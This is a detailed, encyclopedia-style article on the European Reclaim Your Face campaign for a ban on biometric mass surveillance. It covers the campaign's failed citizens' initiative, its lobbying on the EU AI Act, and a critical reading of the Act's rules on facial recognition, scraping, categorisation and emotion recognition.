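# Reclaim Your Face: the European campaign to ban biometric mass surveillance

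## What the campaign demanded, and its petition for a ban

Reclaim Your Face is a campaign by European civil society organisations for an EU-wide ban on biometric mass surveillance. That is their term for using faces, voices, gait or other bodily features to watch people in public spaces in an untargeted or arbitrarily targeted way. The campaign went public in November 2020 and is coordinated by European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights groups. Between February 2021 and August 2022 it ran an official EU petition that needed a million signatures and gathered about 78,000. Its members also lobbied on the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, and fought particular camera systems through complaints and local campaigns.

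### One record or many

A facial recognition system starts by finding a face in an image and aligning it so that the eyes and mouth sit in standard positions. A neural network then turns the picture into a template, which is a list of numbers, often a few hundred. The network is trained to produce similar templates for images of the same person and dissimilar ones for different people. To compare two faces, the system computes a similarity score from their templates and reports a match when the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold finds more of the people the operator is looking for but also flags more strangers.

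Verification compares a face with one stored record, as when a phone checks that the person holding it is its owner. Identification compares a face with many records to find out who someone is, so errors add up quickly. Suppose a system wrongly matches two strangers once in a million comparisons. A phone's owner will hardly ever notice, but a station camera that checks 100,000 passengers a day against a watchlist of 1,000 people will make 100 million comparisons and about 100 false matches a day.

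The campaign would oppose identification even without those errors. To find the few people on a watchlist, the camera has to process the face of everyone who walks past, and EDRi's *Biometric Mass Surveillance* (2020) counts this as surveillance of everyone scanned, even if the system deletes their data afterwards. EDRi left unlocking one's own phone outside the ban because it involves no passers-by.

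### The law before the petition

In the EU, the European Commission proposes laws. The directly elected European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, then amend and adopt them. Two data protection laws already covered biometrics when the campaign began. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to companies and most public bodies, and the Law Enforcement Directive applies to police and criminal justice authorities. Independent data protection authorities in each country enforce both.

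The GDPR forbids processing biometric data to identify people, with exceptions such as explicit consent or a substantial public interest. Operators of street cameras can hardly rely on consent, because nobody can freely give it if they have to agree in order to use the street. The Law Enforcement Directive lets police process such data where "strictly necessary", and member states can pass national laws that permit it. The campaign's main legal objection was to this discretion. Its organisers argued that general principles with broad exceptions had left regulators and courts to strike down deployments one at a time.

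### EDRi and its call for a ban

Ten non-profit organisations from seven countries founded EDRi in Berlin in 2002. It had 44 member organisations when the campaign began, and EDRi's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists 47 members, 12 affiliates and 9 observers. The members include the German hacker association Chaos Computer Club, Privacy International in London and La Quadrature du Net in Paris. Affiliates and observers join the discussions in the General Assembly, but only members vote. The Brussels office, which had 20 staff at the end of 2025, leads the lobbying of EU institutions, while members do most of the litigation and national campaigning. Reclaim Your Face divided the work in the same way.

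EDRi's income in 2025 was €2,467,057. Foundations supplied 72% of it, including Stiftung Mercator and the Ford, MacArthur and Open Society foundations. Another 17% came from companies, 5% from membership fees and 2% from individual donors. According to its *Funding* page, EDRi caps corporate money at 30% of its yearly budget and any single corporate donation at 7.5% of the previous year's income. Vodafone Germany gave €250,000 in 2025, which is within the second limit only if EDRi's 2024 income was more than €3.3 million.

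The call for a ban came in May 2020, six months before the campaign had a name. The Commission was then consulting the public on its White Paper on AI, which proposed to treat remote biometric identification as "high risk" and subject it to mandatory checks before use. Jakubowska and Naranjo (2020) argued in EDRi's position paper, *Ban Biometric Mass Surveillance*, that checks were not enough. They counted at least 15 European countries that had experimented with such technology in public spaces. They called on member states to halt and disclose all deployments that could amount to mass surveillance, and to drop any bills to legalise them. They also called on the Commission to stop funding the research and impose an "immediate and indefinite ban", if necessary by taking governments to court.

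The campaigners' main argument for a ban was that untargeted scanning treats everyone as a suspect in a permanent police line-up. People who know they are being scanned may stay away from protests, meetings or places of worship, and most of the harm falls on groups that the police already watch closely. On this view, no purpose can make the practice proportionate, so safeguards cannot make it acceptable.

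### What counts as biometric mass surveillance

EDRi defines biometric mass surveillance as the large-scale collection, processing or storage of biometric data, done indiscriminately or with arbitrary targeting, when the people passing through the space have no knowledge of it or control over it. One of its examples was Brussels airport in 2019, where police cameras checked all visitors against a watchlist. EDRi judges a search by whom the camera scans, and by that measure almost any live watchlist search in a public space is mass surveillance. Police would call the same search targeted because they are looking for named people. Much of the later argument over the AI Act was about this difference.

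The petition turned the definition into a request for a law. Reclaim Your Face's *Why a European Citizens' Initiative?* reproduces the text, which asks the Commission to prohibit "indiscriminate or arbitrarily-targeted uses of biometrics" that can lead to unlawful mass surveillance. An annex spells out the scope:

- **Uses:** "biometric identification, profiling and related processing or capture". Profiling takes in both the sorting of people by inferred traits and emotion recognition, which the annex says has no reliable scientific basis.
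- **Actors:** public and private bodies alike, so shops and stadiums as well as police. The organisers also wanted to stop them developing or testing such systems.
- **Places:** public and publicly accessible spaces, "including online". A company that gathers faces from social media would fall within the ban without owning a single camera.
- **Timing:** the text draws no line between real-time and retrospective identification. Matching last week's footage of a demonstration would come under the same prohibition as matching a live feed.

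The petition's main text is less absolute than the campaign's slogan. It calls on the Commission to "strictly regulate" biometrics, and bars systems only "insofar as" they can lead to unnecessary or disproportionate interference with rights. On its own, that wording would let a government argue that its system is proportionate. The annex rules out that argument by declaring biometric mass surveillance inherently disproportionate. An open letter that Statewatch (2021) published that spring called for a ban "without exceptions".

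### From registration to signatures

A European Citizens' Initiative is the only kind of petition that obliges the Commission to respond. Organisers must first register it with the Commission, which checks whether it has the power to propose what they want. EDRi's group applied on 15 October 2020. According to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 7.1.2021* (2021), parts of the first version failed because they requested a recommendation, legal action against member states and research, and an initiative may only request a proposal for a legal act. The organisers sent an amended text on 7 December, and the Commission registered it on 7 January 2021.

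EDRi's *ReclaimYourFace activates the public and civil society to ban biometric mass surveillance* (2021) presented the decision as a win in itself, because many politicians and analysts had said that the EU had no power to impose such a ban. Calling it a win is partly right, because the decision named two articles of the EU treaties, on data protection and on the internal market, that could support a law. But at this stage the Commission checks only whether a request "manifestly" falls outside its powers, and it had not yet examined the substance.

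Signature collection opened on 17 February 2021 and was due to close a year later, but the Commission extended the deadline to 1 August 2022 because of the pandemic.

Signatories had to give personal details so that national authorities could verify each signature. Citizens of nine countries, including Germany, France and the Netherlands, had to give their full address and date of birth. Citizens of the other eighteen, including Italy, Spain and Poland, had to give the number of an identity document or a personal identification number. This was awkward for a privacy campaign, and EDRi's *Who, What, Why?*, a guide for supporters, has several paragraphs on encryption and the German security agency's certification of the system. The rules also excluded residents without EU citizenship. EDRi objected with good reason, because it considers migrants among the people most exposed to biometric surveillance.

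If the petition had succeeded, the Commission would have had to meet the organisers and publish a formal reply explaining what it would or would not do, but it would not have had to propose a law. Success required a million valid signatures, and minimum numbers in at least seven countries. Each country's minimum was its number of seats in the European Parliament multiplied by the Parliament's total number of seats, which was 705 at the time. For Germany, with 96 seats, the minimum was 67,680.

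### Collecting on paper and in public

The coalition grew from 12 groups at the launch to 39 when the petition opened for signatures, and to 76 by the end. The campaign's website lists these as 22 leading organisations and 54 partners. Digital rights groups dominate, but the partners include the union federation UNI Europa, Football Supporters Europe, the LGBT+ group All Out and the Spanish Roma foundation Fundación Secretariado Gitano. The campaign described them as coming from 20 member states, although several are based outside the EU, including in Serbia, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Party support came from one side of politics: the German and Czech Pirate parties, the youth wing of Germany's Social Democrats, and four members of the European Parliament from the Green and Left groups.

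For the first year, the pandemic kept most of the work online. Once restrictions eased, the campaign held a "bootcamp" that trained over 80 volunteers from more than seven countries on the issues, data protection and how to approach strangers. The volunteers collected paper signatures in cities including Milan, Rome, Athens and Prague. The campaign also ran the Paper Bag Society, a social media challenge in which people did ordinary tasks with a paper bag over their heads to show that hiding one's face is not a practical defence. Amnesty International, a campaign partner and EDRi observer, ran a parallel campaign, Ban the Scan, which started in New York in January 2021.

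### The result

Reclaim Your Face's *How do we make a change?* page gives a final count of 78,092 signatures, just under 8% of the target. The petition averaged about 150 signatures a day but needed almost 1,900. Almost 30,000 signatures came from Germany, which has less than a fifth of the EU's population, but this was still less than half of Germany's national minimum.

The campaign's financial declaration lists six contributions totalling €46,786, of which €44,786 came from EDRi and €2,000 from the German group Digitalcourage. The European Citizens' Initiative Forum (2026), an EU website, gives the same total. The number of signatures is the organisers' own count, because national authorities verify signatures only when an initiative claims to have reached one million. For other initiatives, the Forum relies on what organisers report. EDRi's *Looking back at 2022* reports "over 80 000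 signatures" and "nearly 100 organisations", but the campaign's own lower figures are safer to use.

### Why it fell so far short

Reclaim Your Face's closing statement, *Goodbye ECI, hello AI Act negotiations!* (2022), said the petition was handicapped by the pandemic and by the lack of targeted advertising on social media. The coalition had refused to buy such advertising because it depends on tracking people, but the statement said all six initiatives that had succeeded by then had used it.

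The pandemic explains little of the petition's shortfall in signatures, because two other initiatives passed a million during it. Stop Finning, an initiative against the trade in shark fins, collected signatures from January 2020 to January 2022, and Save Cruelty Free Cosmetics collected them from August 2021 to August 2022.

The advertising argument is harder to test, since the official data show how much initiatives raised but not how they spent it. The table lists the sums raised, combining the 2026 figures with the more exact ones that the European Citizens' Initiative Forum (2023) gave for older initiatives.

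| Initiative | Declared funding | Reached one million |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on conversion practices | €0 | Yes |
| Cohesion policy for the equality of the regions | about €11,900 | Yes |
| Stop Finning | €17,360 | Yes |
| Stop Destroying Videogames | about €20,000 | Yes |
| Stop Vivisection | €23,651 | Yes |
| **Reclaim Your Face** | **€46,786** | **No** |
| End the Cage Age | €392,000 | Yes |
| Good Clothes, Fair Pay | €730,516 | No |
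| Save Cruelty Free Cosmetics | €2,160,615 | Yes |

Five of the fourteen initiatives that had succeeded by February 2026 declared less money than Reclaim Your Face. Declared funding is an imperfect measure because allies can provide publicity that doesn't appear in the accounts. But an initiative that raised €20,000 or nothing is unlikely to have gathered a million signatures by spending money.

Those initiatives must have had some other way of reaching a very large audience. Reclaim Your Face says that every signature came through a partner organisation or that partner's supporters, and that the partners together represented "over half a million" people. Even if all of them had signed, the petition would have gathered only about half the signatures it needed. So the refusal to advertise probably did matter, but mainly because the coalition had no other way to reach people who had never heard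 of it.

The identity checks may also have reduced the number of signatures. Among unsuccessful initiatives since 2020, the ten countries with the most signatures per head are the nine that ask for an address and Italy, which asks for a document number. Wealth or stronger campaign groups could also explain that pattern, and every successful initiative worked under the same rules.

### Influence without the signatures

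In its closing statement, the campaign nevertheless called the petition the "most politically powerful ECI ever". The phrase comes from an unnamed insider at the European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body, so it is weak evidence of the petition's influence. The campaign also listed political events that came after the petition opened: the EU's data protection bodies called for a ban in June 2021, the Parliament backed one in a non-binding vote that October, and both lead negotiators on the AI Act supported one in May 2022.

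The signatures seem unlikely to have caused any of this. Remote biometric identification was already on the Commission's agenda in the White Paper of February 2020, before EDRi published its call. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, two months after signing opened. EDRi had told supporters that large national totals would help win over undecided parliamentarians and governments, but outside Germany the petition averaged fewer than 2,000 signatures per country.

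The coalition is a more plausible source of influence. The petition gave organisations a reason to join and something specific to ask of their members, and they could point to its registration when anyone said that the EU could not act. By the time signature collection closed, they had spent more than a year citing the petition and its registration in meetings about the AI Act.

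## Lobbying on the AI Act, from the 2021 proposal to the final text

While volunteers collected signatures, EDRi's Brussels office was trying to get the ban into the AI Act. Parliament and the Council spent almost three years amending the Commission's proposal. Campaigners needed to show lawmakers that biometric surveillance was already under way in Europe, and two studies from 2021 gave them examples.

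### What was already in use

EDRi commissioned the first study from the Edinburgh International Justice Initiative, whose student researchers worked with EDRi staff. *The Rise and Rise of Biometric Mass Surveillance in the EU* (Montag, Mcleod et al., 2021) compared examples from Germany, the Netherlands and Poland with national, EU and international law. It concluded that authorities and companies often used intrusive systems for minor purposes, such as catching shoplifters, and called them "pilots" to avoid scrutiny. It also found that the Dutch police kept facial images of suspects for 20 to 80 years, even after an acquittal.

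The study's largest count comes from the Dutch police's register of private security cameras, set up in 2016. By December 2019, owners had registered almost 230,000 cameras, 88% of which filmed at least some public space, according to Biometric Update's *Europe heading for ‘open-ended biometric mass surveillance’*. After a crime nearby, the police can obtain the footage and search it with their facial recognition software. The figure therefore counts cameras whose footage the police could search afterwards, not cameras that recognise faces themselves.

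Some other examples were weaker than the publicity suggested. In *Biometric mass surveillance flourishes in Germany and the Netherlands* (2021), EDRi said that authorities in Cologne had "deployed facial recognition systems" outside LGBTQ+ venues, places of worship and doctors' surgeries. But the study's German summary, *Mehr und mehr biometrische Massenüberwachung in der EU* (2021), describes the cameras as "biometric-ready". Such cameras could support facial recognition, which is a good reason to object to them, but their presence doesn't show that the police ever switched it on. The main Polish example was a compulsory app that made people in Covid quarantine send a selfie within 20 minutes of a request. The app compared each selfie with an earlier photo of the same person. This was verification at home, so it falls outside the campaign's own definition of biometric mass surveillance.

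The second study, *Biometric and behavioural mass surveillance in EU Member states* by Ragazzi, Mendos Kuskonmaz and colleagues, covered the whole EU. It drew mainly on public documents, with interviews for some case studies. The Greens/EFA group in the European Parliament, an alliance of Green and regionalist parties, commissioned it under two of its members, Patrick Breyer and Saskia Bricmont. Breyer, a German Pirate Party politician, was one of the four members of the European Parliament (MEPs) who publicly backed Reclaim Your Face.

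According to the Greens/EFA study (2021), police in 11 of the 27 member states already matched suspects' photos against databases after a crime. The study gives the number of states expected to follow as seven but names eight, the number Bertuzzi also reported in *Facial Recognition Technologies Already Used In 11 EU Countries And Counting*. It also lists one of the eight, Portugal, among the states that had no such plans.

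Live identification was much rarer. The researchers documented seven cases in public spaces, including Brussels airport, Berlin's Südkreuz station and the Nice carnival, and four in commercial venues such as stadiums and supermarkets. Many were short pilots. The researchers thought commercial use was far more common than they could document, because companies don't have to disclose it.

They recommended a ban on both live and retrospective identification. This went further than their chapter on deployments, where they accepted that retrospective searches within a judicial investigation should not, in principle, amount to mass surveillance. In that chapter, they worried about the databases. The French police database covered 21 million people, and police could connect live cameras to such a database once a law allowed it. The two studies are better evidence that governments were building the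 means for mass surveillance than that such surveillance was already widespread.

### Whether safeguards could be enough

The AI Act regulates uses of AI according to their risk. It bans a few and allows "high-risk" ones subject to duties such as documentation and human oversight. The campaign wanted the Act to ban face scanning in public because it considered processing everyone's face disproportionate, however accurate the system.

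Case law gives this argument some support. The Greens/EFA researchers cite a 2020 judgment on telecoms data, *La Quadrature du Net*, in which the EU's Court of Justice held that automated analysis of personal data in itself interferes with people's rights. But the same line of cases allows targeted measures against terrorism and serious crime if they are strictly necessary and a court or independent body reviews them. The researchers concede that targeted biometric surveillance may therefore be lawful, though they doubt that a watchlist search in a public space can count as targeted.

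The main opponent of a ban in Parliament was the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), the largest group there. In a 2021 debate, as Rogal (2021) reported in *MEPs back ban on AI-driven mass and indiscriminate surveillance*, its members asked colleagues to keep an open mind about the technology's benefits. Home Affairs Commissioner Ylva Johansson cited the quick arrest of the suspected killers of the Dutch journalist Peter R. de Vries as a success for digital policing, and denied that lawmakers had to choose between protecting rights and protecting lives. Opponents of a ban most often cited missing children, terrorist attacks and serious crime. They argued that requiring a judge's approval and limiting use by time and place would prevent abuse.

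Campaigners replied that a search for one missing child would still scan everyone else's children. They also argued that the cameras and the database would have to be in place before any emergency, and police could then use them for less serious purposes. The second argument is stronger, because a single short search at one station intrudes only slightly on each passer-by and might save a life. The case for a ban therefore has to rest on what permanent installation would lead to. Relying on safeguards was also a problem, because existing law already required strict necessity and Montag and colleagues found that data protection authorities lacked the resources to enforce it.

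The two sides also argued about accuracy. Suppose 100,000 people pass a camera, ten of them are on the watchlist, and the system wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. It will produce about 100 false alerts and at most ten true ones, so at least nine in ten alerts will be wrong. The European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence in criminal law and its use by the police* (2021) includes the same warning in its preamble.

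The calculation shows that most alerts can be wrong even at a low error rate when very few of the people scanned are wanted. The search can still be useful, because an officer can dismiss many false alerts by comparing two photos, and checking 110 people is far less work than checking 100,000. At an error rate of 0.001%, there would be about one false alert and most alerts could be right, so an objection based on errors gets weaker as systems improve.

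### The Commission's proposal and the first replies

In its 2020 White Paper, the Commission had treated remote biometric identification as high risk. Its proposal of 21 April 2021 moved one form, real-time identification by police in publicly accessible spaces, to the list of prohibitions, with three exceptions. Police could use it to search for missing children and other victims of crime, to act against a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, and to look for suspects in 32 categories of offence if the maximum sentence was at least three years. A court or independent authority had to approve each use, although in urgent cases approval could come afterwards.

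The move from high risk to prohibition came after almost a year of lobbying by EDRi and its allies, and 116 MEPs had also written to support limits. The campaign plausibly had some influence, but its part is hard to isolate because the Commission had consulted widely.

The campaign agreed with the principle of the prohibition but objected to almost everything else about it. The prohibition did not cover companies, public bodies other than the police, or any retrospective searches. Campaigners also feared that governments could treat its exceptions as EU permission for scanning that data protection law already forbade.

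Two official bodies soon asked for much the same ban as the campaign. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees the EU's own institutions. In their *Joint Opinion 5/2021* (2021), which the Commission had requested, they asked lawmakers to prohibit any use of AI in publicly accessible spaces to automatically recognise people's faces or other features, such as gait, voice and keystrokes. They also asked for a ban on systems that sort people by traits such as ethnicity or gender, and on systems that infer emotions. Computer Weekly reported that the heads of the two bodies said remote biometric identification would mean "the end of anonymity" in public places.

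The opinion did not bind lawmakers, but it made the ban much harder to dismiss as an activists' demand. EDRi presented it as confirmation of what it had long argued. The regulators did agree with EDRi, but they work on data protection every day and could have reached the same view without a campaign.

Parliament took its first position in a non-binding resolution on AI in policing, separate from the Act. Petar Vitanov, a Bulgarian Social Democrat, wrote the draft. The civil liberties committee approved it in June 2021 by 36 votes to 24, with 6 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs concerned about use of artificial intelligence by police and judicial authorities*. Some EPP members then tried to delete the call for a ban on mass biometric surveillance, but the full Parliament rejected their amendments, as Agence Europe reported in *MEPs vote in plenary on use of artificial intelligence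 by police*.

The resolution passed on 6 October 2021 by 377 votes to 248, with 62 abstentions, according to *EP Resolution on AI in Criminal Law and Policing* (Pingen, 2021). Rogal reported that all but seven EPP members voted against it, while the Social Democrats, liberals and Greens voted solidly in favour. The European Parliament declared that mass surveillance with AI "by definition" fails the tests of necessity and proportionality, a claim the annex to the campaign's petition had made nine months earlier. Breyer called the vote historic. EDRi said only that the resolution could influence later debates on the AI Act, according to Computer Weekly.

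### Governments and police seek exemptions

Most of the pressure in the Council was for fewer limits. Investigate Europe, a team of journalists, analysed more than 100 documents from closed meetings of the member states' ambassadors. On 18 November 2022 the French representative told the others that the exclusion of security and defence from the Act "must be maintained at all costs". The Commission had excluded only military uses. France wanted any authority to be exempt when it acted for national security, and eight countries, including Italy, Sweden and Hungary, later supported it.

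On 6 December 2022, ministers in the Council adopted a position that excluded national security from the Act and widened the exceptions for real-time identification. A threat no longer had to be imminent, threats to critical infrastructure now counted, and governments could add offences that carried a maximum sentence of at least five years. Germany's governing parties had called for an EU-wide ban a year earlier. After the agreement, Biometric Update reported that Germany appeared to be moving back towards Parliament's side.

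Statewatch's *EU’s secretive “security AI” plans need critical, democratic scrutiny, says new report* describes how the European Clearing Board, a little-known body of police officials from the member states, worked extensively to weaken the Act's safeguards. Police forces have since claimed credit for many of the exemptions. Their claims need the same caution as the campaign's, because France and other governments wanted exemptions for their own reasons.

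### Parliament votes for a full ban

Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act were Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat, and Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian liberal. In May 2022, both came out in favour of a ban. The same month, the campaign asked MEPs to change the Commission's text so that it covered private as well as public bodies, included retrospective identification, and had no exceptions. EDRi followed up with *Remote biometric identification* (2023), a guide meant to help lawmakers tell acceptable biometric systems from unacceptable ones.

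Two committees approved Parliament's version on 11 May 2023 by 84 votes to 7, with 12 abstentions. The full Parliament approved it on 14 June by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, after rejecting EPP amendments that would have allowed real-time searches for missing people, terrorist threats and suspects in serious crimes. The defeat of these amendments is better evidence that a majority wanted the ban than the final vote, which was on the whole Act.

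Parliament's position was the campaign's greatest success in the legislative process. It extended the ban on real-time identification to everyone and removed every exception. It also came close to banning retrospective identification.

| | Commission, April 2021 | Council, December 2022 | Parliament, June 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Real-time identification by police** | Ban with three exceptions | Ban with wider exceptions | Ban without exceptions |
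| **Real-time identification by others** | High risk | High risk | Ban |
| **Retrospective identification** | High risk | High risk | Ban, except for police searches over a specific serious crime, with a court's prior approval |
| **Emotion recognition** | No ban | No ban | Ban in policing, border control, workplaces and education |
| **Excluded from the Act** | Military uses | Military, defence and national security uses | Military uses |

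Parliament adopted nearly all of the specific changes the campaign had requested a year earlier. Breyer was an ally inside Parliament, and both lead negotiators were on the campaign's side. But Parliament had already backed a ban in 2021, and the data protection authorities had recommended one before that. There is good evidence that the campaign helped shape the demand for a ban and keep lawmakers' attention on it, but much less that the vote would have gone the other way without the campaign.

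### The deal and the missing word

Parliament, the Council and the Commission then had to agree on one text in a closed negotiation called a trilogue. Other civil society groups joined the lobbying. Biometric Update reported that the Brussels office of the Center for Democracy and Technology urged MEPs to resist any additions to the list of police exceptions.

Governments pressed harder as the negotiations neared their end. According to minutes that Investigate Europe obtained, France, Italy and five other states asked in late November 2023 for a longer list of crimes that would justify real-time identification. Greece demanded an exclusion for prisons and border zones. In a paper of 24 November, France defended searching for people by signs of their religion or political opinion, such as a badge, when they were involved in violent extremism or posed a terrorist risk. It had also warned that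 companies might move elsewhere if the rules were too strict.

The last round began on 6 December. Spain, which chaired the Council, wanted to finish before the 2024 European elections. An official who was in the room told the journalists that the negotiators had talked through the night and started on the prohibitions only at six in the morning.

Under the deal of 8 December, Parliament gave up its full ban and accepted real-time identification by police for a limited set of purposes, including the search for suspects in 16 kinds of crime. It also agreed to exclude national security from the Act. A source on Parliament's side called that battle "one of the toughest" and said "we lost it". Parliament won a requirement for police to get approval from a court or independent authority, and a list of crimes half as long as the Commission's. Its ban on emotion recognition survived only for workplaces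 and education.

The governments' influence is easier to trace than the campaign's, because the minutes record what the governments asked for. The final text includes what France demanded in November 2022, but not the additional crimes that some states in the Council wanted on the list.

The limits on retrospective identification became looser after the political agreement. When Parliament announced the agreement, it said that police could use this method only in a targeted search for someone convicted or suspected of a "serious crime". Officials then drafted the legal text behind closed doors, and the final version requires only "a criminal offence". It is not clear who asked for the change. The change mattered a great deal to the campaign because police in 11 countries were already running retrospective searches, while live identification was still confined to a few sites.

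Parliament approved the final text on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. Two months later EDRi published *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act* (2024), a guide for groups that wanted to keep opposing the practice under the new law.

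## What the AI Act bans and permits, measured against the demands

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its bans have applied since 2 February 2025. Its four biometric bans cover live identification by police, the scraping of face images, some biometric categorisation and some emotion recognition. Most other systems of these kinds are legal but count as high-risk.

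Parliament and the Council amended the Act in July 2026 through a law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks the changes in the text. The amendments did not change the wording of the four biometric bans, but they moved the dates for high-risk systems.

### Live identification by police

Article 5(1)(h) bans the use of real-time remote biometric identification for law enforcement in publicly accessible spaces. Unlike the other three biometric bans, it doesn't stop anyone from selling such a system. "Real-time" includes searches with short delays, so police cannot avoid the ban by briefly delaying the results. But the Act sets no time limit after which a search counts as retrospective.

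Police may still scan live if it is strictly necessary for one of three purposes:

- a targeted search for particular victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or a search for missing people
- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a present or foreseeable threat of a terrorist attack
- locating or identifying someone suspected of one of 16 kinds of offence, if the offence carries a maximum sentence of at least four years in that country

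The offences include terrorism, murder, rape, drug trafficking, environmental crime and sabotage, but not ordinary theft. The four-year threshold refers to the maximum sentence, so a suspect who would probably get a much shorter one can still qualify.

Before police can use any of these exceptions, their member state must pass a law specifying which purposes and offences it allows, and notify the Commission within 30 days. In a country without such a law, police are under the full ban on live scanning that the campaign wanted. Governments may be stricter than the Act but not more permissive. EDRi's 2024 guide suggests, for example, raising the sentence threshold to six years or allowing only a judge to give approval.

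Where a national law exists, police must assess the system's impact on fundamental rights and register it in an EU database. Each use then needs prior approval from a court or an independent administrative authority, which must limit how long and where police use the system and whom they look for. In an urgent case, police can start at once and request approval within 24 hours. If approval is refused, they must stop immediately and delete all the data and results. They must also report each use to the data protection authority and to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. A decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone may not be based only on a match.

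These controls are much more detailed than those in the Law Enforcement Directive, but they don't resolve the campaign's basic objection, because the camera still scans every passer-by.

EDRi has therefore looked for limits in the wording. Under Article 5(2), police may use live identification only "to confirm the identity of the specifically targeted individual". EDRi, drawing on the law professor Douwe Korff, takes this to mean that police must already know whom they are looking for, which would rule out scanning a crowd without a particular person in mind. The word "confirm" supports this reading, but the exception for suspects also covers "identification", an odd word if police always know who the person is. EDRi's argument against permanent installations is better, because each approval must be limited to the time and area strictly necessary. A city could hardly run live cameras all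 year in case of an attack under that limit.

### Searches of recorded footage

The Act treats retrospective identification as high-risk, whoever does it. Police have extra duties under Article 26(10), which the European Commission's *Article 26* page reproduces. They may search for a person suspected or convicted of any criminal offence, but they must request authorisation beforehand or within 48 hours.

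A court can authorise a retrospective search, as can an administrative authority whose decisions are binding and open to judicial review. For live searches, the Act also requires the administrative authority to be independent, but it does not state this requirement for retrospective ones. The omission matters because EDRi warns that in some countries a police body can grant administrative approval.

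Police need no authorisation for the "initial identification of a potential suspect" if they rely on verifiable facts directly linked to the offence. On a plain reading, this exception covers an ordinary use of the technology, in which a camera films an unknown man breaking into a shop and police run his face against their database to get a name. The authorisation rule would then apply mainly when police already have a suspect and want to find out where he has been.

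Article 26(10) rules out untargeted searches with no link to a crime, a criminal proceeding, a genuine threat of a crime or a particular missing person. Police could not identify everyone in last week's footage of a demonstration just to learn who had attended, but they could search for any marchers who had thrown stones. They must record each search in the case file and report on their use of the system every year.

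In its 2024 guide, EDRi told campaigners that police could not use retrospective identification until their country had updated its law to meet these conditions. Article 26(10) contains no such requirement. The Law Enforcement Directive still applies, however, and requires police to show strict necessity.

A separate law, the Prüm II regulation, published in April 2024, widens the range of photos that police can search. Police forces already exchanged DNA, fingerprint and vehicle data, and the regulation adds facial images and police records, as eucrim's *Prüm II Regulation Enters Into Force* explains. According to the summary on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal portal, member states must open their photos of suspects and convicted people to automated searches by other member states and by Europol, the EU's police agency. They must include photos of victims where national law permits. Police may search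 only in individual cases, for offences that carry at least a year in prison, and trained staff must confirm any match.

EDRi and six of its members set out their position in *Respecting fundamental rights in the cross-border investigation of serious crimes* (2022), and in *Automated data exchange in Prüm II* (2024) EDRi asked Parliament to reject the final text. It argued that the threshold was too low, because the Court of Justice distinguishes between fighting serious crime and fighting minor offences. It also expected the exchange to encourage more governments to adopt facial recognition, and objected that nobody has to review the first list of possible matches unless police go on to request personal details. The low threshold seems the more serious problem, because police can't do much with a list of faces without names.

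### Why the rules on recorded footage are late

The duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. The Omnibus moved them to 2 December 2027 for the systems listed in Annex III of the Act, which include remote biometric identification. The amended dates in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113* cover the whole section of the Act that contains Article 26, and the site's *Article 26* confirms the new date. The rules on retrospective identification, including the authorisation requirement and the ban on untargeted searches, will therefore start 16 months later than planned. The rules on live identification are in a different chapter and already apply.

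Police forces that already have the technology may get much longer to comply. Under Article 111, quoted in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, the Act applies to "operators" of older high-risk systems only if the systems later undergo significant changes. The Act defines operators to include any body that uses a system, which covers the police.

The final deadline for public authorities is 2 August 2030, according to *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by EDRi, Amnesty International, Access Now and other groups. Soares (2026), in *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, gives 31 December 2030, but that date applies to the EU's large shared databases. A police force that starts using face-matching software before December 2027 could therefore search recorded footage until August 2030 without the authorisation that the Act requires,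 limited only by data protection law and national law.

### Scraping, categorisation and emotion recognition

The other three bans apply to companies as well as public bodies, and they cover sale as well as use.

Article 5(1)(e) bans AI systems that "create or expand" facial recognition databases through untargeted scraping of face images from the internet or CCTV. EDRi's example is Clearview AI, an American company that built its search engine this way. The petition had asked for a ban that covered online spaces, and this is the closest the Act comes to one. The ban leaves out targeted scraping and other biometrics such as voices. Because it applies to creating or expanding a database, it is less clear whether it prohibits searching an existing one.

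Article 5(1)(g) bans biometric categorisation systems that use people's biometric data to infer their race, sex life, sexual orientation, union membership, or political, religious or philosophical views. It does not cover systems that infer gender, disability or health. It probably also does not cover cameras that look for religious badges, a use France defended during the negotiations, because a badge is not a bodily characteristic.

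The same article makes an exception for labelling or filtering lawfully acquired datasets "or categorizing of biometric data in the area of law enforcement". A government could read the last phrase as exempting its police from the ban altogether. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) describe the exception more narrowly, as covering the labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired datasets, "including in the area of law enforcement". On that reading, police could sort an archive of photos but not people walking down a street.

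Article 5(1)(f) bans emotion recognition only in workplaces and education, and even there allows it for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* page gives the example of checking how tired a pilot is. A shop can analyse its customers' expressions, and police or border guards can use purported lie-detection software, provided they comply with data protection law and, from December 2027, the Act's duties for high-risk systems. Since August 2026, anyone using a permitted system has had to inform the people exposed to it, but law enforcement is exempt.

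When lawmakers reopened the list of bans for the Omnibus, they added AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. Those bans took effect on 2 December 2026. EDRi and its partners complained that the same law left emotion recognition in policing and migration untouched. They asked Parliament to reject the whole package, but it entered into force on 27 July 2026, as the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reported.

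### Companies, security services and borders

The ban on live identification applies only to law enforcement, including anyone acting on behalf of the police. It does not cover a supermarket that scans its customers for known shoplifters for its own purposes. EDRi's guide calls such uses "already prohibited by the AI Act" in its summary, but later says that the Act does not ban them.

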